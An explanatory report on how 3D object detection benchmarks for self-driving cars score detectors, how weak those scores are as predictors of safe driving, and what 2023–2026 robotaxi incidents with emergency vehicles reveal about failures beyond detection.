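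A variant moves each box along the object's true path and measures the error relative to the vehicle's position a few seconds later. This helps with objects that are far away now but will soon be close. The published score still uses absolute errors, so a box that sticks out 30 centimetres too far, which might cause needless braking, counts the same as one that leaves 30 centimetres of the object uncovered, which might cause a scrape.

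### Weighting by time to collision

Criticality metrics measure how necessary it is to detect each object. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines criticality as the need to perceive an object in order to avoid a dangerous situation. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction.

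Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, turn this time, TTC, into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

The weight is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Suppose a vehicle is driving at 36 km/h with four other cars around it. Two detectors each miss one car and produce no false alarms.

| Car | Time to collision | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
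| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped in the lane, 20 m ahead | 2 s | 0.82 | found | missed |
| Crossing at a junction | 3 s | 0.18 | found | found |
| Oncoming in the other lane | none | 0 | found | found |
| Parked behind the vehicle | none | 0 | missed | found |
| **AP** | | | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Share of the total weight found** | | | **100%** | **18%** |

The weighting shows a difference that AP misses, but its fixed time scale gives too little weight to early detection at higher speeds. At 36 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in one second and brakes firmly has to respond to a stopped car by the time it is two seconds away. At 120 km/h, it has to respond by 4.3 seconds away, where the weight is only 0.004. A detector that first found the car at 3.5 seconds would lose almost no score, although firm braking could no longer prevent a collision.

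The full EPSM metric also considers how closely two road users will pass, and uses the highest of several criticality values. This solves the problem with the stopped car, because its closest distance is zero. But it also gives a criticality of 0.95 to an oncoming car that will pass safely at 3.5 metres. A separate rule for pedestrians sets criticality to 1 inside a circle with a radius of 5 to 6 metres at walking speed. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds.

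EPSM multiplies criticality by the likely severity of a collision. For pedestrians, the severity formula uses the vehicle's speed and the person's age. At 50 km/h, the severity is about 0.50 for an eight-year-old and 0.72 for a 70-year-old, because older people are more likely to suffer serious injuries. EPSM would therefore penalize missing the child less than missing the 70-year-old if criticality were equal. This difference follows from accident data, but a benchmark's makers would have to decide whether they want it to affect scores.

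In one simulated scene, a car approaches from the left and the detector never reports it. EPSM's object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car gets closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The example shows how the metric works but is weak evidence about real detectors, because Gamerdinger and colleagues generated the detections with a statistical model.

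### Weighting by the braking required

How hard a vehicle would have to brake depends on its speed as well as on the time left. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore calculate the deceleration needed to avoid a missed object. If the object ahead is moving at a constant speed or standing still, the formula is

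a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For a vehicle at 36 km/h, a stopped car 20 metres ahead requires braking at 2.9 m/s², and one 10 metres ahead requires 7.1 m/s². At 120 km/h, a stopped car 144 metres ahead already requires 4.1 m/s². The study classes anything from 4 m/s² as critical, so it would flag the case that the time-to-collision weight nearly ignores.

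For each missed object, one metric records the hardest braking required while the detector was missing it. For false alarms, a second metric multiplies the average unnecessary braking by how long the false object persisted, which gives the speed the vehicle would lose. A false alarm that lasts 19 seconds can therefore cause a greater speed loss than several brief ones. A third metric estimates how hard the vehicle would have to swerve.

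The study applied these metrics to three systems on the nuScenes validation scenes. The counts below are for cars, and each car or false alarm counts once, no matter how many frames it appears in.

| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | False cars | Critical false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megvii with AB3DMOT tracking | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
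| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

BEVFusion produced far fewer critical false alarms than the other two detectors, but more critical misses than either. This may be partly because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three, even though a given confidence score can mean different things in different detectors.

The counts of critical misses are also much too high. The program first checks whether a collision is possible by drawing an ellipse around each vehicle that covers where it could go within five seconds. At five seconds, each ellipse extends 26 metres to either side. The check doesn't account for lanes or kerbs, so it can treat cars on the other side of the road as possible collisions. About 90% of the missed cars counted as critical were outside the self-driving vehicle's path, and they were typically more than 20 metres to the side.

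A stricter check, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses (including trucks) across all three systems from 2,946 to 47. This check can overlook a collision that would happen only if someone changed direction. The true number is probably in between, but a metric whose result can change sixtyfold with one assumption is not ready to support a safety claim. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metric for finding cases to examine, and say it cannot replace closed-loop tests.

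### Do detection scores predict driving in simulation?

In a recorded drive, the car behaves the same whatever the detector reports. In a closed-loop test, the detector's output controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one, so an error can change what happens next. If the detector misses an object, the vehicle may crash, or it may recover when the detector finds the object a moment later.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested which detection scores predict good driving. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. They ran each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The tracking software and the planner, a neural network called PlanT, stayed the same, and the simulator supplied the lane and traffic light information,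 so detection was the main thing that varied.

The table shows how strongly the detection scores correlate with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The correlations are given as absolute values.

| Detection metric | Driving score | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
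| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS, which the study adapted slightly, correlated better with the driving score than average precision did, partly because of how it matches boxes and partly because it includes terms for errors in position, size, orientation and velocity. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres, whereas the study's average precision required an overlap of 70%. When Schreier and colleagues removed all the error terms from NDS, its correlation with the driving score was still 0.82.

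The two planner-based metrics did worse, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. This is a reason for caution about such metrics, although Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL. Weighting average precision by closeness raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. They explain that this weighting rewards cautious driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route.

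With only 16 detectors, it is uncertain how much more strongly NDS correlates with the driving score than average precision does. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and 0.51 to 0.93 for average precision. Both intervals would be wider if they accounted for the detectors coming in pairs of the same design. The overall finding that driving scores were higher with better detectors is much more secure.

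Even that finding may not apply to the top of a leaderboard. Half of the detectors were trained for only half as long as the others, which probably spread the scores out and made a strong correlation more likely. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores on the same drives that produced the driving results. Published benchmark scores come from other streets and other sensors, so they would probably predict driving less well.

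### Later evidence

More recent studies mostly compare planners rather than detectors, so they test the result only indirectly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between a planner's closed-loop driving score and the average distance between its planned path and a reference path. The NAVSIM benchmark's score, which includes safety and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners, although one planner ranked third on the NAVSIM score and fifth in closed-loop driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports weaker correlations than earlier work, and improves them by giving more weight to errors in situations where the driving model is uncertain.

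An offline score can rise while driving gets worse. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) retrained a published planner in the usual way. Its offline score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop tests its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score measured each planned path as a whole, but the vehicle follows only the start of a path before planning again, so a small speed error at the start can build up.

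Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same camera detector on small and larger versions of each image and compared the resulting decisions. The larger version often helped the detector find more objects, but when it affected the driving loss, it made the loss worse in 34% to 62% of cases. In one nuScenes frame, the detector found a bus that it had missed in the smaller image. The bus was outside the car's path, but its estimated position was inside the path, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

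This is consistent with Schreier and colleagues, because a detector can be better on average and still cause a worse decision in many individual frames. The larger image also left most frames unaffected, changing the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 in one nuScenes test. Pham Cong and Luong scored one decision at a time, so their study does not show whether the errors would have led to collisions.

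They also found that two planners could respond in opposite ways to the same change in detection. A PKL score therefore depends partly on the planner used to compute it, and a company with a different planner might get a different ranking. Benchmarks could reduce this dependence by reporting results for several planners and treating a large disagreement between them as a sign that the ranking is unreliable.

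Better detection would prevent only some collisions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined planners that work directly from sensor data and found that they had detected the object they hit in 71% to 85% of their collisions and missed it in 11% to 21%.

Closed-loop tests can more directly count the failures that matter for braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) runs several versions of a camera system on 155 simulated routes, three times each. It counts how often each version fails to brake when it should, brakes hard unnecessarily, or has a collision it could have prevented. Separate software steers along the route and has no information about other road users, so the test isolates braking but cannot show whether the vehicle would have swerved.

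### Objects that no weight can bring back

PKL, support distance error and the criticality metrics all compare a detector's output with a list of true objects. If a filter has removed an object from that list, its weight makes no difference. This is easy to see in a formula for weighted recall:

weighted recall = Σ (w × s × f) / Σ (w × s)

Here w is the object's weight, s is 1 if the benchmark scores the object and 0 if the benchmark has removed it, and f is 1 if the detector finds the object and 0 if not. When s is 0, the object adds nothing to either sum, however large w is.

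Suppose the example with four cars also includes an ambulance on course to hit the autonomous vehicle in 1.5 seconds. Its weight is 0.95. If detector A misses the ambulance, its weighted recall falls from 100% to 51% when the benchmark scores ambulances, but stays at 100% when it excludes them.

Weighting errors can worsen the effect of dropping an object from the benchmark. If the ambulance has been dropped and detector A labels it a truck, the detection can count as a false alarm. That false alarm barely affects ordinary AP, but a time-to-collision weight makes it one of the most heavily penalized errors because the ambulance is so close to hitting the car.

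PKL has the same problem if its list of true objects leaves out ambulances, as the ten nuScenes classes do. The planner would predict driving on from the annotations but braking from the detector's output, which includes the ambulance. PKL would then penalize the correct detection as a dangerous error and give a better score to a detector that missed the ambulance.

Some of the new metrics add their own filters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a "planning-aware" average precision that removes occluded objects before scoring. A child stepping out from behind a parked van could therefore be excluded just when early detection would help most. Kaul and colleagues' results cover only cars and trucks, so they provide no evidence about missed pedestrians.

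Researchers could fix part of this with existing data by calculating PKL or braking demand with all 23 annotated object types on the nuScenes training and validation scenes. That would not help with people whom the annotators never boxed. Philion and colleagues placed imaginary objects all around the car to see where a false alarm would change the plan most. The same method can show where a missed object would matter, but not whether the detector missed a real one.

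A simulator avoids gaps in the annotations because it has the position of every object in the scene, but it can test a detector on ambulances or half-hidden children only if its developers included them.

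## What road incidents with emergency vehicles show

nuScenes drops all 49 of its ambulance annotations, so its score cannot reveal whether a detector finds ambulances. On the road, driverless cars have got in the way of emergency crews often enough that in July 2026 the US road safety agency told developers to fix the problem. It is tempting to treat the gap in the benchmark as a cause of the trouble on the road. But in several of the better-documented incidents, the car had apparently detected the other vehicle and went wrong later.

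A self-driving car can fail at five points when it encounters an ambulance. It may fail to detect the vehicle, mistake it for an ordinary van, miss that its lights and siren are on, misjudge where it is heading, or get all of this right and still choose the wrong manoeuvre. Detection benchmarks test only whether software finds the vehicle and, if they have a suitable class, whether it recognises the type.

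### The federal demand of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. In the letter (NHTSA, 2026), he describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Others "failed to recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

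Morrison gives no dates, places or numbers, and he names no company. *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) treats Waymo, which had driverless cars in 11 US cities, as the obvious target. Morrison's wording also does not distinguish a car that fails to detect a flare from one that detects it but drives on, since both have failed to "recognize and respond". He calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a limitation in a system's design rather than a broken part.

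He also rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The nuScenes training and validation scenes contain only two ambulances in 4.7 hours of driving, but a large fleet can still meet ambulances often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars. If each drove ten hours a day and met ambulances at the nuScenes rate, the fleet would meet about 16,000 a day. The true figure could be much lower because that rate is very rough and probably too high, but even a tenth of 16,000 would be more than 1,000 encounters a day.

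News reports differ on what the companies had to do by the end of July. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) describes a directive to present solutions by then. Morrison himself committed NHTSA to scheduling meetings by that date to hear the companies' solutions. He set no deadline for fixing the problem and no specific penalty, but warned that the agency would keep using its enforcement powers. A week later, according to Axios, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does for similar concerns.

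The companies' proposals at those meetings do not appear to be public. Morrison told Bloomberg News that he wanted rules on how driverless cars behave, and tests to measure that behavior, before President Trump's term ends (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). NHTSA also announced in its press release for the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it was drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017.

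At the same time, NHTSA has been making it easier to put driverless cars on the road. In a later package, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency promised faster work on performance standards and allowed Zoox to run robotaxis commercially.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

The best-known incident happened on March 1, 2026, after a gunman opened fire in Austin's nightlife district. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. A commander of the local ambulance service testified about this at a city hearing that The Austin Chronicle covered.

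Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes a bystander's video of what followed. The car stood sideways across the road, partway through a U-turn, with the ambulance behind it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff. He then switched off the automated driving and drove the car into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route, and officials said the delay had no serious consequences.

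According to Waymo's explanation in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the car immediately began the U-turn to clear the way. If so, it had detected the ambulance and identified the need to make room, and the failure was in the choice of manoeuvre, because a car standing sideways blocks more of a street than one pulled over to the kerb.

The U-turn may instead have been part of the car's route, since it was on its way to pick up a passenger. The video isn't enough to tell, but the car's logs probably are, since they should record when it detected the ambulance, how it classified the vehicle and why it turned. Waymo answered officials' questions in private briefings and declined to attend a public meeting about the incident, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

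The incident also exposed a weakness in the backup. Waymo's remote assistants do not steer the cars, according to company material quoted in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). They respond to specific requests for help from the driving system. If the system does not detect that the car is blocking an ambulance, it may therefore not send a request. Public accounts do not make clear whether this car sent one.

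Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024, and the city classed about a third of them as safety issues. The count includes only reported incidents, so it does not give a failure rate. In late May, a Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). This account does not show whether the car had detected the trucks.

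### Three incidents with more evidence about the cause

Recall reports are often more informative than videos because companies have to describe the defect. Two Waymo recalls involve the same problem of responding to special lights, signs and vehicles, though neither concerns ambulances.

Drivers must not pass a school bus while its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on September 22, 2025, and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. The car had evidently detected the bus, but it either misread the arm or chose the wrong moment to go. A car whose detector had a perfect score on the nuScenes bus class could make the same mistake.

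The other recall covers 3,871 cars. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

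That "and/or" covers two different failures. In one, the car identifies the lane as closed but enters it anyway to avoid something else. In the other, it may detect every cone but fail to infer that together they close a lane. Both can happen without a missed cone, so scoring a type of object, as nuScenes does with cones, does not ensure that a car will interpret those objects correctly.

Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones, a change in priorities and lower speeds when a car detects that it may be in one. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles in such zones. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, but in early November one of its cars tried to pass two highway patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes of Interstate 280 in San Francisco to slow the traffic behind them. When one patrol car swerved in front of the Waymo, the Waymo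 tried to go around it, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*.

The Waymo must have detected the patrol car, since it steered around it. The system may have classified the patrol car as an ordinary car driving erratically, or recognised it as police without interpreting the weaving as a signal to stay behind. Barmann asks whether Waymos recognise police cars only when their lights are flashing, but nobody has publicly established why the Waymo drove around this one.

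California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". The main reason, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, was that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

### Earlier crashes into emergency vehicles

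Driver-assistance systems, which need human supervision, have a longer record of hitting emergency vehicles. In 2022, NHTSA published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit first-responder or road-maintenance vehicles, most of them stopped. In most of the crashes, the Tesla gave a collision warning just before impact, and automatic braking intervened in about half. Where there was video, the driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before the crash.

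Detection is most likely to have been at fault in these cases. The warnings suggest that most of the cars registered an obstacle eventually, but far too late. It is harder to tell whether the software had failed to detect it earlier or had detected it and discounted it. Driver-assistance software of that period often discounted stationary radar returns, because signs and bridges produce them all the time. At 105 km/h, a car travels about 230 metres in eight seconds, well beyond the range at which nuScenes, Waymo Open or Argoverse 2 scores a detector.

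NHTSA's investigation focused on whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add controls and alerts for that purpose, not to improve the detection of fire trucks.

The collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire truck in San Francisco on August 17, 2023, points to a different failure. The robotaxi entered a junction on a green light while the fire truck, on an emergency call, was using the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Cruise said its car identified the truck almost as soon as the truck came into view, and also picked up the siren, but had trouble predicting the truck's path because the truck was in the wrong lane. The car braked too late to avoid the collision, and its passenger was injured.

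If Cruise was right, adding fire trucks to a detection benchmark would not have exposed the problem. A path prediction test might have, if it included emergency vehicles breaking the usual traffic rules. The California DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated, but the explanation of what the software did came from Cruise.

### Where each encounter went wrong

| Incident | Did the car detect the vehicle or object? | Likely failure | Evidence that could settle it |
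| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla crashes, 2018–2022 | usually, but very late | detection, or discounting a stationary object | raw detections from the last eight seconds |
| Cruise and fire truck, 2023 | yes, according to Cruise | predicting the path | predicted paths before braking |
| Waymo and school bus, 2025 | yes | reading the stop arm, or choosing when to go | the state the car assigned to the arm |
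| Waymo in Austin, 2026 | probably, by Waymo's account | choosing the manoeuvre | the reason for the U-turn |
| Waymo in Bay Area construction zones, 2026 | unclear | understanding the closure, or setting priorities | cone detections and the planner's costs |
| Waymo and highway patrol, 2026 | yes | recognising police, or understanding the signal | the type assigned to the patrol cars |
| Waymo in Dallas, 2026 | unknown | unknown | almost any log from the car |

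Outsiders have none of the evidence in the last column. I would also treat the "yes" answers that rest on a company's word with some caution, because it is less embarrassing for a robotaxi company to say it saw a vehicle but could not predict its path than to say it did not see the vehicle.

The selection of incidents probably hides detection failures too. Cars that stop across the street end up in the news, but nobody films a car that fails to notice an ambulance and causes no delay because it is in another lane.

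### What flashing lights do to a camera detector

Flashing emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for a camera detector to recognize, although they are meant to make it easier to notice. Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, tested four widely used detector designs on vehicles with flashing emergency lights. Detection confidence rose and fell as the lights flashed, sometimes dropping below the threshold for reporting an object. Bright lamps cause glare that changes from one image frame to the next.

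The timing of missed detections can matter as much as their number. Suppose a camera takes 12 images a second and an emergency vehicle's lamp flashes twice a second, lit for three images and dark for the next three. If glare hides the vehicle whenever the lamp is lit, the detector finds the vehicle in half of the images but never in more than three in a row. Tracking software that requires four successive detections before accepting an object would never accept the vehicle. A detector that missed the vehicle in a random half of the images would have the same recall, but it would eventually find the vehicle in four successive images.

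Feldman and colleagues also developed a method that makes detectors more resistant to the lights. With two of the designs, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33, and it was fast enough for use in a moving car.

The paper cites the Tesla crashes as a motive for the work, but its experiments do not show that flashing lights caused any of them. The results also apply less directly to robotaxis with lidar, which should still return points from a fire truck when the camera image is full of glare. A public benchmark could check for the effect by comparing recall on the same vehicles with their lights on and off, but the two ambulances in nuScenes are far too few for that.

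### Learning to read the lights

Once a car has detected an ambulance, it still has to determine whether the lights are on. The flashing-light label in nuImages would be a starting point. Fong and colleagues know of no study that has trained a program to predict it. The nuImages images come from nearly 500 recordings, compared with 83 for nuScenes, so they are a more varied sample, although they may still include few emergency vehicles.

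A single image is weak evidence about a flashing light, because the camera may catch the lamp while it is dark. More keyframes may not help. nuScenes keyframes are half a second apart, so a lamp that flashes exactly twice a second will be at the same point in its cycle in every keyframe and look permanently on or off. Ambulances have several lamps that flash at different times, which makes the problem less severe.

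The raw data suit this task better than the annotations do. The nuScenes cameras record 12 images a second, and the benchmark allows detectors to use half a second of past data. That gives about six images from each camera, enough to cover a full cycle of that lamp. Annotators would only have to mark each emergency vehicle's lights as flashing or not, and the detector could use the images between annotated frames.

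Fong and colleagues list lidar, cameras, radar and positioning equipment on the nuScenes cars, but no microphones. An ambulance's siren may be audible from around a corner long before any of those sensors can detect the vehicle. Changing the nuScenes class list or range limit would not make it possible to test whether a car responds to the siren.

### New rules in Texas and California

Texas has responded with rules that require companies running driverless fleets to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and that give the state more oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The legislature passed the underlying law, Senate Bill 2807, in 2025, before the Austin shooting, so the shooting cannot have been the original reason for it.

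In April 2026, California announced changes that let police cite a company when its driverless car commits a moving violation and let local officials restrict driverless cars' access to an area during an emergency (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

Keeping driverless cars out of an area has a practical advantage over better detection because it prevents them from blocking the street whatever the cause, including software that mistakes an ambulance for a van. But officials need time to set up the restriction. In Austin, the car blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call, so officials would have had to close the area to driverless cars within that time.

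### What companies say about testing and training

In 2017, Waymo described a day of tests with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona. Their vehicles followed, passed and led Waymo's cars while the cars' sensors recorded them, to build a library of how emergency vehicles look and sound at different speeds, distances and angles. The cars also had microphones to detect sirens. These recordings are much closer to what an autonomous car needs than a few seconds of an ambulance that happened to drive by.

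Motional also treats emergency vehicles as a separate problem, with the second neural network mentioned earlier, even though its own public benchmark drops them.

Companies also train responders. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports on Waymo's visits to emergency departments and training for crews in San Antonio. Such training can shorten a blockage, as it may have done in Austin, where the officer took over the car. But moving the car still occupies an officer during an emergency. Morrison made the same objection to Bloomberg News, pointing out that crews do not bring extra people to move cars.

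These accounts describe effort but give no success rate. The most useful figure would be the share of encounters in which the car gave way without delaying anyone, reported separately for emergency vehicles approaching from behind, ahead and a side street. If a fleet meets more than 1,000 ambulances a day, a handful of filmed failures could mean that the system is right 99.9% of the time, or that it fails much more often and most failures aren't filmed.

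### Why the incidents do not put the blame on public benchmarks

The companies in these incidents train and test their cars on private data with their own lists of object types, rather than relying on nuScenes. Waymo's internal list is almost certainly longer than the three classes scored in its public benchmark. Even if a Waymo failed to recognise an ambulance, that would not show that the class list of another company's dataset contributed to the failure.

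Benchmarks could have influenced these systems indirectly. Engineers read papers that report nuScenes scores and may adopt detector designs that scored well, including designs that nobody tested on ambulances. But a company would normally retrain such a detector on its own data, and no public evidence traces any of these failures to a benchmark.

A benchmark score could have given little warning of these incidents. Scoring ambulances would help find detectors that miss them or mistake them for something else, but it would not test the U-turn in Austin or the path prediction in San Francisco. Crash statistics can also miss such incidents. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, but the blocked ambulance in Austin would not count as a crash because nothing collided.

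## What a safety claim needs beyond a benchmark score

To argue from a high detection score to a safe vehicle, a company has to assume that:

1. the objects in the test resemble those the vehicle will meet in service
2. the objects that the benchmark removed do not matter
3. the score describes the detector at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses
4. errors in single frames predict how long the detector will keep missing the same object
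5. the rest of the vehicle responds well to what the detector reports

If any of these is false, the argument fails, even if the benchmark score is high. For example, Cruise said that its robotaxi detected the fire truck in San Francisco and crashed because it predicted the truck's path badly.

### Which objects the claim covers

A nuScenes score is better evidence about a self-driving taxi that works by day in the districts where the data was collected than about one that works in another city, on a highway or at night.

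Whether a removed object matters depends on what the vehicle has to do about it. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, used the German road traffic code to work out which object types need to be distinguished. They listed the duties that the code places on a driver and the object types that each duty concerns, then merged types to which a driver owes the same duties and kept the rest separate. For example, a driver may have to yield to a pedestrian but not to a wild animal, so a detector has to distinguish the two.

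This produced 39 categories. About half were things a car cannot collide with, such as locations. Mori and colleagues added six more to reflect how likely or severe a collision would be. The resulting categories only partly matched the classes in existing datasets.

A company could use such a list to justify leaving out a class by showing that none of the vehicle's duties depends on it. But Mori and colleagues' method leaves out attributes that can change over time, including whether a light is flashing, and an ambulance's priority depends on that. They also point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse, but average precision doesn't account for the direction of a mistake.

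### The threshold the vehicle uses

AP summarises a detector's precision over many confidence thresholds, but a vehicle uses only one or a few. It might slow down gently for a low-confidence pedestrian detection and brake hard only for a high-confidence one, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

Suppose two detectors are each tested on 100 pedestrians. Detector P ranks 70 correct boxes above all its false alarms, and then its precision drops to 50%. Detector Q has a precision of about 90% throughout.

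| | Detector P | Detector Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision up to 70 pedestrians found | 100% | 90% |
| Precision after that | 50% | 90% |
| Most pedestrians it can find | 92 | 90 |
| AP | 0.70 × 1.00 + 0.22 × 0.50 = 0.81 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| Pedestrians found at a precision of at least 90% | 70 | 90 |

Detectors P and Q have the same AP, but if the vehicle needs 90% precision before it brakes hard, P misses 30 pedestrians and Q misses 10. If the vehicle can tolerate 50% precision, P is slightly better. The developer therefore has to state the required precision before anyone can tell which detector is safer.

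Precision also doesn't show how often false alarms occur. A detector that draws 20 boxes per frame at ten frames a second, with a precision of 99.9%, produces 720 false boxes an hour. Most may be harmless because they last one frame or lie outside the vehicle's path, but precision doesn't measure that either.

### How long a miss lasts

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and has 90% recall. If its misses are independent, the chance of missing an object for a full second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But recall would also be 90% if the detector missed one unusual object in ten for the whole encounter and detected the other nine in every frame.

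Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of frames in which the detector misses an object, and c the chance that another miss follows in the next frame. The chance that it misses an object in k successive frames is

m × c^(k − 1)

For a miss rate of 10% and ten frames, or about one second, this gives:

| Chance that another miss follows (c) | Chance of missing an object for ten frames |
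| --- | --- |
| 0.1 (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,120 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

A detector's benchmark score can overstate or understate the danger. A detector that misses an object in 30% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, will miss about one object in 170,000 for ten frames in a row. A detector that misses an object in only 2% of frames, but has a 95% chance of missing it again in the frame after a miss, will do so for one object in 79. The second detector is about 2,000 times as likely to miss an object for that long, even though its recall is 98% and the first detector's is 70%.

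Short gaps in detection make an object's speed harder to estimate. Tracking software can usually fill these gaps, but it cannot track an object that the detector never reports.

The formula uses the same value of c for every object. If c is close to 1 for a few unusual objects and low for the rest, using the average understates the number of long misses. A better test would count long misses directly for each object, on a dataset labeled more frequently than nuScenes.

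### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Companies rarely publish theirs in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a camera detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian, and a second program checks whether the image resembles the training data. If both checks pass, the car brakes.

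The safety case begins with the conditions in which SMIRK may operate. These are single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian has to be upright and moving at less than 15 km/h in a straight line, or standing still. The detector's requirements refer to those conditions:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
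- no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- no more than one false detection per 1,000 images
- in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian missed in more than one image
- an estimated position within 50 centimetres of the true one

The distances fit the speed limit. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so a requirement that extends to 80 metres includes the point at which the radar triggers the alarm. Under the earlier stopping-distance assumptions, the car would need about 33 metres for an emergency stop on a dry road and about 57 metres with firm braking.

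Borg and colleagues also fixed the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections to one per 1,000 images on part of the development data. At ten images a second, that rate would still produce 36 false detections an hour if the detector decided alone. The limit is reasonable only because the system also requires the radar to detect something on a collision course.

The rule about sequences is stricter than it looks, because it allows a detector to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five images in only 1% of sequences. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of pedestrians would do so in about 4% of sequences, and it would have to cut its miss rate to 3.3% to meet the rule. If each miss lasted through all five images, the rate would have to fall to 1%. This kind of requirement cannot be expressed as an AP score.

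To cover the stated conditions systematically, the test set places each simulated person in 616 scenarios that vary the walking speed, the direction and the starting distance, from 10 to 100 metres. Engineers from a company that had not developed the detector ran the final test and reported results separately for near and distant pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women, children, and people partly outside the image.

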